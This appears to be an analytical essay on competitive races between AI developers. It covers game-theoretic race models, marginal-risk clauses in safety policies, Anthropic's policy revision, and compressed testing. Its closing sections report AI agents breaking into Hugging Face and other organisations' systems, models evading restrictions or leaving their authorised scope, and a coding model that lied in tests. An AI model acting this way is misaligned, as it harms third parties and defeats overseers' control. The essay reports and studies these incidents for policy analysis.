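Armstrong and colleagues also varied the number of teams and what each team knew. The table applies the paper's formulas to a case where enmity is 1 and each team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 2.

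| What each team knows | Chance of disaster with two teams | With five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

More teams usually make the race more dangerous. They can make it safer when teams know only their own capabilities and these vary widely. Only weak teams then cut corners on safety, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams. For example, if capabilities range from 0 to 10, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 1.3% to 0.5%.

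In this example, knowing rivals' capabilities makes the race more dangerous because a team that discovers a close rival has a reason to take fewer safety precautions. When enmity between teams is low, however, they can be safer if they know everyone's capabilities than if they know only their own.

The percentages illustrate the model's logic and aren't forecasts, since nobody has measured the enmity between AI developers or how much they give up by being careful. The model also assumes a single winner and leaves out customers and regulators who might punish a careless team.

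### When a small lead doesn't guarantee victory

In the original model, the team with the highest score always wins, however small its lead. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck to a race between two states:

$$P(\text{A wins}) = \frac{\exp(m k_A)}{\exp(m k_A) + \exp(m k_B)}$$

Here $k$ is a state's capability minus its care, and $m$ measures how decisive the race is. With a lead of 0.2 in $k$, A wins about 60% of the time when $m$ is 2 and 98% when $m$ is 20. As $m$ grows without limit, the model becomes the one Armstrong and colleagues used.

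This changes the conclusion about information. States that learn each other's capabilities may cut corners if they find they are close, but they may also compete less hard if they find they are far apart. Emery-Xu and colleagues show that the second effect is stronger unless the race is very decisive. In their main example, public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge when $m$ is below 6, the point at which a lead of 0.2 wins about 77% of the time. Knowing nothing is still at least as safe as knowing only one's own capability.

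They illustrate the two effects with the Cold War. The Soviet Union exaggerated its missile programme in the late 1950s, so the United States believed it was behind and built missiles quickly. By 1961 the United States had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. The public launch of Sputnik in 1957 showed that the two countries' space programmes were close, and the United States launched its own satellite four months later. These cases fit the model but don't test it, because other models could explain them too.

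AI developers publish their models' test results, and rivals can try a released model the same day, so the case with public information is the closer comparison. Whether this openness is dangerous depends on how decisive developers think the race is. Several companies now sell leading models, which suggests that a small lead doesn't win everything. But a manager who believes that the first company to automate AI research will pull away from the rest has more reason to cut corners.

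The original model may also understate the danger, because only the winner's care affects the risk of disaster in it. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that states take less care if the loser can cause a disaster too, since each bears the full burden of its own care but shares the benefit. With an enmity of 0.9 and equal responsibility for safety, states that don't know their capabilities take only 55% as much care as in the original model, assuming they were not already taking full care there. The version with shared responsibility seems closer to the AI industry, where every developer releases models.

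Whether close rivals are dangerous depends on the assumptions. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe study when states use a risky technology before learning how to make it safe. According to a summary by Emery-Xu and colleagues, a larger gap between rivals lowers the risk when enmity is low but raises it when enmity is high. A laggard that badly wants to stop the leader may gamble on unsafe technology because it is so far behind.

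Restraint is more feasible in other models. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) places developers in a network and finds that a few well-connected developers that always choose safety can ease the race. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models countries. In its model, losing control of a superintelligent AI harms everyone, and that harm can outweigh the benefit of a safe victory. Countries could then prefer a moratorium out of self-interest.

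### Safety policies that refer to competitors

Some developers' safety policies include marginal-risk clauses, which let a developer relax its safeguards, or avoid triggering them, if a rival's comparable model is already available with weaker safeguards. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a London non-profit, found explicit or implicit versions of these clauses in at least six policies (*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, 2025). The table shows the policies as they stood in October 2025. Anthropic has since replaced its clause.

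| Developer | Trigger | What may change | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A rival passes, or is about to pass, a capability threshold without equivalent safeguards, posing a serious risk to the world | The safeguards Anthropic requires | Acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate |
| OpenAI | A rival develops or releases a system with "high" or "critical" capability without comparable safeguards, and OpenAI rigorously confirms it | Safeguards for that capability | No meaningful increase in overall risk, a public announcement, safeguards still stronger than the rival's, and evidence to support this |
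| Google DeepMind | Its model is not meaningfully different in capability from public models with weaker security | The recommended security level | None stated |
| Meta | The catastrophe in question could happen without Meta's model | Whether the model counts as a critical risk | None stated |
| Microsoft | Existing tools, including open-weight models, already give similar help | The risk level Microsoft assigns | None stated |
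| Amazon | Public research or existing tools already give similar help | Whether the model reaches a threshold | None stated |

OpenAI's clause has the most demanding conditions. It is also easier to monitor than Meta's, Microsoft's or Amazon's, which affect how each company assesses risk. If Meta decides that a rival's model could enable the same attack, Meta's own model may never reach the critical threshold, so Meta would have no safeguard to relax and nothing to announce. Amazon's wording may not cover rival models, since its policy gives internet search as the example of an existing tool.

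The clauses themselves may have spread between developers. Anthropic's 2023 policy allowed it to loosen restrictions only in an "extreme emergency" and after consulting the government. Anthropic broadened this exception in October 2024, and within about six months the other five companies had published policies that compared their models with what was already available. But METR had already recommended a similar exception in 2023, and four of the five published their policies in February 2025, the month of the Seoul deadline, so we can't conclude from the dates alone that they copied Anthropic.

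### Does relaxing a safeguard add much risk?

The argument for these clauses is clearest for misuse. If a terrorist can already get help with a biological weapon from a rival's unguarded model, a developer that guards an equally capable model takes on the burden of safeguards while protecting few people. Williams and colleagues accept that this is intuitively reasonable but say it depends on conditions that may not hold. The terrorist has to know about the unguarded model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using the two models together.

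The argument is weaker for accidents. If a chatbot sometimes encourages suicidal users, a second company that relaxes its safeguards exposes its own users to the same danger. It is weaker still for loss of control. If each inadequately guarded model has an independent 1% chance of escaping human control, the chance that at least one of five such models escapes is about 4.9%.

A developer would also have to assess its rival's model and safeguards correctly. More than nine months after adding precautionary safeguards to Claude Opus 4, Anthropic still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high, according to Holden Karnofsky's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). A company that can't determine how risky its own model is will find it harder to judge a competitor's, especially if concluding that the competitor is careless would save it money.

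Safety standards could slip even if every developer assesses risk accurately. Suppose six developers relax their safeguards in turn, and each raises the total risk by 5%, an amount it considers small. Together they raise the total by 34%. No developer has broken its own rule, because each measured its increase against the risk level left by the one before. Williams and colleagues call this a "boiling frog" dynamic. They also describe a faster version, in which one developer abandons a safeguard and several others follow at once.

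OpenAI's promise to remain more protective than the rival would limit how far its safeguards could fall, but wouldn't keep them at their original level. If safeguards could be rated from 0 to 100, OpenAI could drop from 80 to 41 in response to a rival at 40, provided it met its other conditions. Other developers don't have to stay above the rival at all. Isaak Mengesha, a researcher at the University of Amsterdam, makes a related objection in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2026). He thinks developers should find it useful to state in advance how they will respond to one another, but points out that the only response Anthropic's clause specified was to relax safeguards. He proposes a public registry of developers' planned responses to emergencies, so that each would know what to expect from the others.

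### Has a developer used its clause?

Anthropic appears to have replaced its clause without using it. Karnofsky discusses invoking it as something the company might have done later, and the new policy says that a situation in which a careful developer pauses while careless ones continue "has not yet arisen".

OpenAI has promised to announce any use of its clause, so its use should be visible. OpenAI had an opportunity to use it in February 2026, with the disputed release of GPT-5.3-Codex. This was its first model with "high" cyber capability, and OpenAI acknowledged that its precautions might not appear to meet its policy. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, reports that OpenAI defended the release by calling the policy's wording ambiguous and arguing that the disputed safeguards applied only to models that could also act independently for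 long periods. OpenAI didn't rely on a rival having weaker safeguards.

A developer therefore doesn't need a marginal-risk clause to relax its standards. It can read its existing rules narrowly, which requires no assessment of a competitor and no public notice. Counting how often developers invoke these clauses would miss such readings and any influence competitors had on them.

### Why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

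Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed the company's commitment not to train or release a model capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptably low. Security strong enough to stop a state from stealing a model became a recommendation for the whole industry. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards against chemical and biological misuse and promised to publish a roadmap of safety goals and regular reports on the risks of its models.

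The policy also reversed how competitors affect Anthropic's standards. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company previously started from strict requirements and could relax them if other developers didn't match them. It now starts from weaker requirements and strengthens them if other developers strengthen theirs, or if it has a clear lead.

Anthropic promises to delay development or release for safety in two situations, both involving models that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams. In the first, it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. Anthropic would then resemble Armstrong and colleagues' leader, which can take more care when its lead is large. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that it is safe, and Anthropic has yet to match them.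 If a competitor develops a better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at a similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it but won't necessarily delay development or release.

The old and new rules would work much the same if developers knew everything about each other, but they differ when evidence is missing. Under the old policy, Anthropic needed a reason to relax its safeguards, whereas it now needs evidence about its competitors before its promise to match them applies. If it has five relevant competitors and each has an independent 80% chance of providing that evidence, the chance that all five do so is about 33%.

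Anthropic attributed the easing of its safety restrictions to a collective action problem. It argued that if one developer paused while others continued with weak safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made no sense if competitors were "blazing ahead".

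Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, put less weight on rivals and wrote that the changes were mainly meant to correct flaws in the old policy. The next set of safeguards included protection against state-backed attackers, which he saw no plausible way to achieve within about two years without a pause or something close to one. Declaring that a model had crossed the relevant threshold could therefore have been extremely damaging to the company. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models lacked dangerous capabilities, though he didn't think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements.

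He also rejected the comparison with a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides would be better off if both held back. In his view, some companies close behind the leaders would treat a pause by Anthropic as an opportunity. He also did not expect anyone to be alarmed if Anthropic invoked the old exception, because developers could spend a long time unable to show either that their models were safe or that they were dangerous. He thought other companies might just learn that they could abandon inconvenient commitments.

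Critics think the promise was valuable even if Anthropic might not have kept it. Williams and Freund argue that because of the promise, releasing an unsafe model would have damaged Anthropic's reputation more, and that a pause could have spurred governments to act. Gallagher, writing for the Midas Project, thinks the policy failed because it applied only to Anthropic, and that other companies will also back away from their commitments. Williams and Freund share that worry. They reacted negatively at first, but came to prefer an honest statement of Anthropic's limits to a promise it was unlikely to keep.

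Karnofsky makes a good case that the old policy encouraged wishful assessments, but this is a weaker reason to drop every promise to pause. Anthropic could have kept a narrower one, such as a promise to delay for a fixed period while outsiders reviewed its evidence. That would have limited the disadvantage of pausing, though not eliminated it.

Competition clearly influenced Anthropic's decision to revise its rules, since the company gave it as a reason. But Anthropic was responding mainly to what it expected rivals to do, and it did not name any competitor whose weaker safeguards had forced the change. The revision is therefore stronger evidence of pressure to match rivals than of one developer copying another.

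### Did other developers change their rules afterwards?

By July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's reviewers thought that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also backed away from pausing. This doesn't show that they followed Anthropic, because some of their loosening came before Anthropic's. Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that its use of some protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones, and OpenAI added its marginal-risk clause two months later. Anthropic may have been responding to the same pressures as its rivals.

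Developers' policies also didn't all change in the same direction. Google DeepMind removed its sentence about other organisations' protocols in September 2025, although it kept a weaker version of the idea. OpenAI rewrote its policy in August 2026 because of its own model's cyber abilities, so the rewrite doesn't look like a copy of Anthropic's February revision.

Anthropic has continued to revise its own thresholds. In February, a model would cross the threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons if it could significantly help a moderately resourced team with expert backing. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, a model crosses it only if it can substitute for scarce, world-leading expertise. This seems harder to reach, though Anthropic may have been trying to define the danger more precisely. Changes like this make it difficult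 to tell when a standard has fallen, let alone whether a rival caused it.

### Rival launches and testing time

There is more direct evidence that developers speed up when a rival does. Google had kept its most capable chatbot from the public before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In January 2023, *The New York Times* reported that Google planned to "recalibrate" the level of risk it would accept when releasing AI, according to a company presentation. Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, the following month. After the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI would bring some releases forward.

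In these cases, developers responded to a rival's product, but an earlier release doesn't always mean less testing. The best-documented case of an earlier release with less testing is GPT-4o, which OpenAI launched on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. *The Washington Post* reported that OpenAI's safety team had to fit its tests for catastrophic risks into one week. According to *The Wall Street Journal*, executives wanted to launch before Google's event. OpenAI denied cutting corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its staff. Much of the reporting relied on unnamed employees, but it is good evidence that Google's schedule affected how long OpenAI spent on testing.

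The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that OpenAI was giving some testers only days to assess new models, compared with six months for GPT-4. People familiar with the work blamed competition for the shorter tests, while OpenAI said automated tests had made the process more efficient. Developers also release smaller updates more often than they used to, so shorter tests don't necessarily mean they are taking less care.

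The later cases that Gallagher describes are weaker evidence about rivalry. In February 2026, Google released an updated version of Deep Think, which scored 84.6% on a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google had promised new safety evaluations after a material improvement, but at first it pointed to the older model's evaluations. It later said it had done additional tests. In August 2025, xAI set a limit of 50% on how often a model could lie in a standard test, and a week later it released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time. xAI argued that the limit didn't apply to a coding model.

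Both companies had commercial reasons to release their models. Gallagher attributes such decisions to competition, but a monopolist would also want to sell a finished product without waiting for more tests. To attribute a release to pressure from a rival, we would need evidence that the company would have waited longer without the rival's product, such as internal messages or a launch date that moved after a competitor's announcement. The reporting on GPT-4o comes close to providing such evidence.

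### When OpenAI and Anthropic paused in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their work in 2026, which is the main evidence that competition does not always make developers hurry. On 18 August, Axios reported that OpenAI had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face. The company kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic wrote on 31 August that it had stopped external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

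In September, after more incidents in which its agents evaded restrictions, OpenAI went further and paused other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. Reuters, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, then reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon eight days later. OpenAI may have held back because another incident would have brought lawsuits, regulation and lost customers. The simplest race model leaves out these consequences and predicts that OpenAI would cut corners with competitors this close. OpenAI had also begun releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, so delaying the next version probably hurt it less than delaying its first competitive product would have.

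Anthropic probably paused at least partly for its own reasons, rather than only to match OpenAI's August pause. It had disclosed in July that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests, so both companies had reasons to stop. Mark Zuckerberg said Meta also delayed a model that year over safety and security concerns, but he thought an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary.

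Karnofsky wrote in February that he didn't believe any leading company would unilaterally pause or slow development by a significant amount because of a safety policy. The August pauses were too short to refute him, and they followed actual incidents. But they suggest that a developer can stop some work for a few weeks without an agreement with its rivals, at least when its own models have just broken into someone else's systems. When OpenAI paused again in September, it said it would resume once it was confident in its additional safeguards, and it didn't make this conditional on anyone else pausing.
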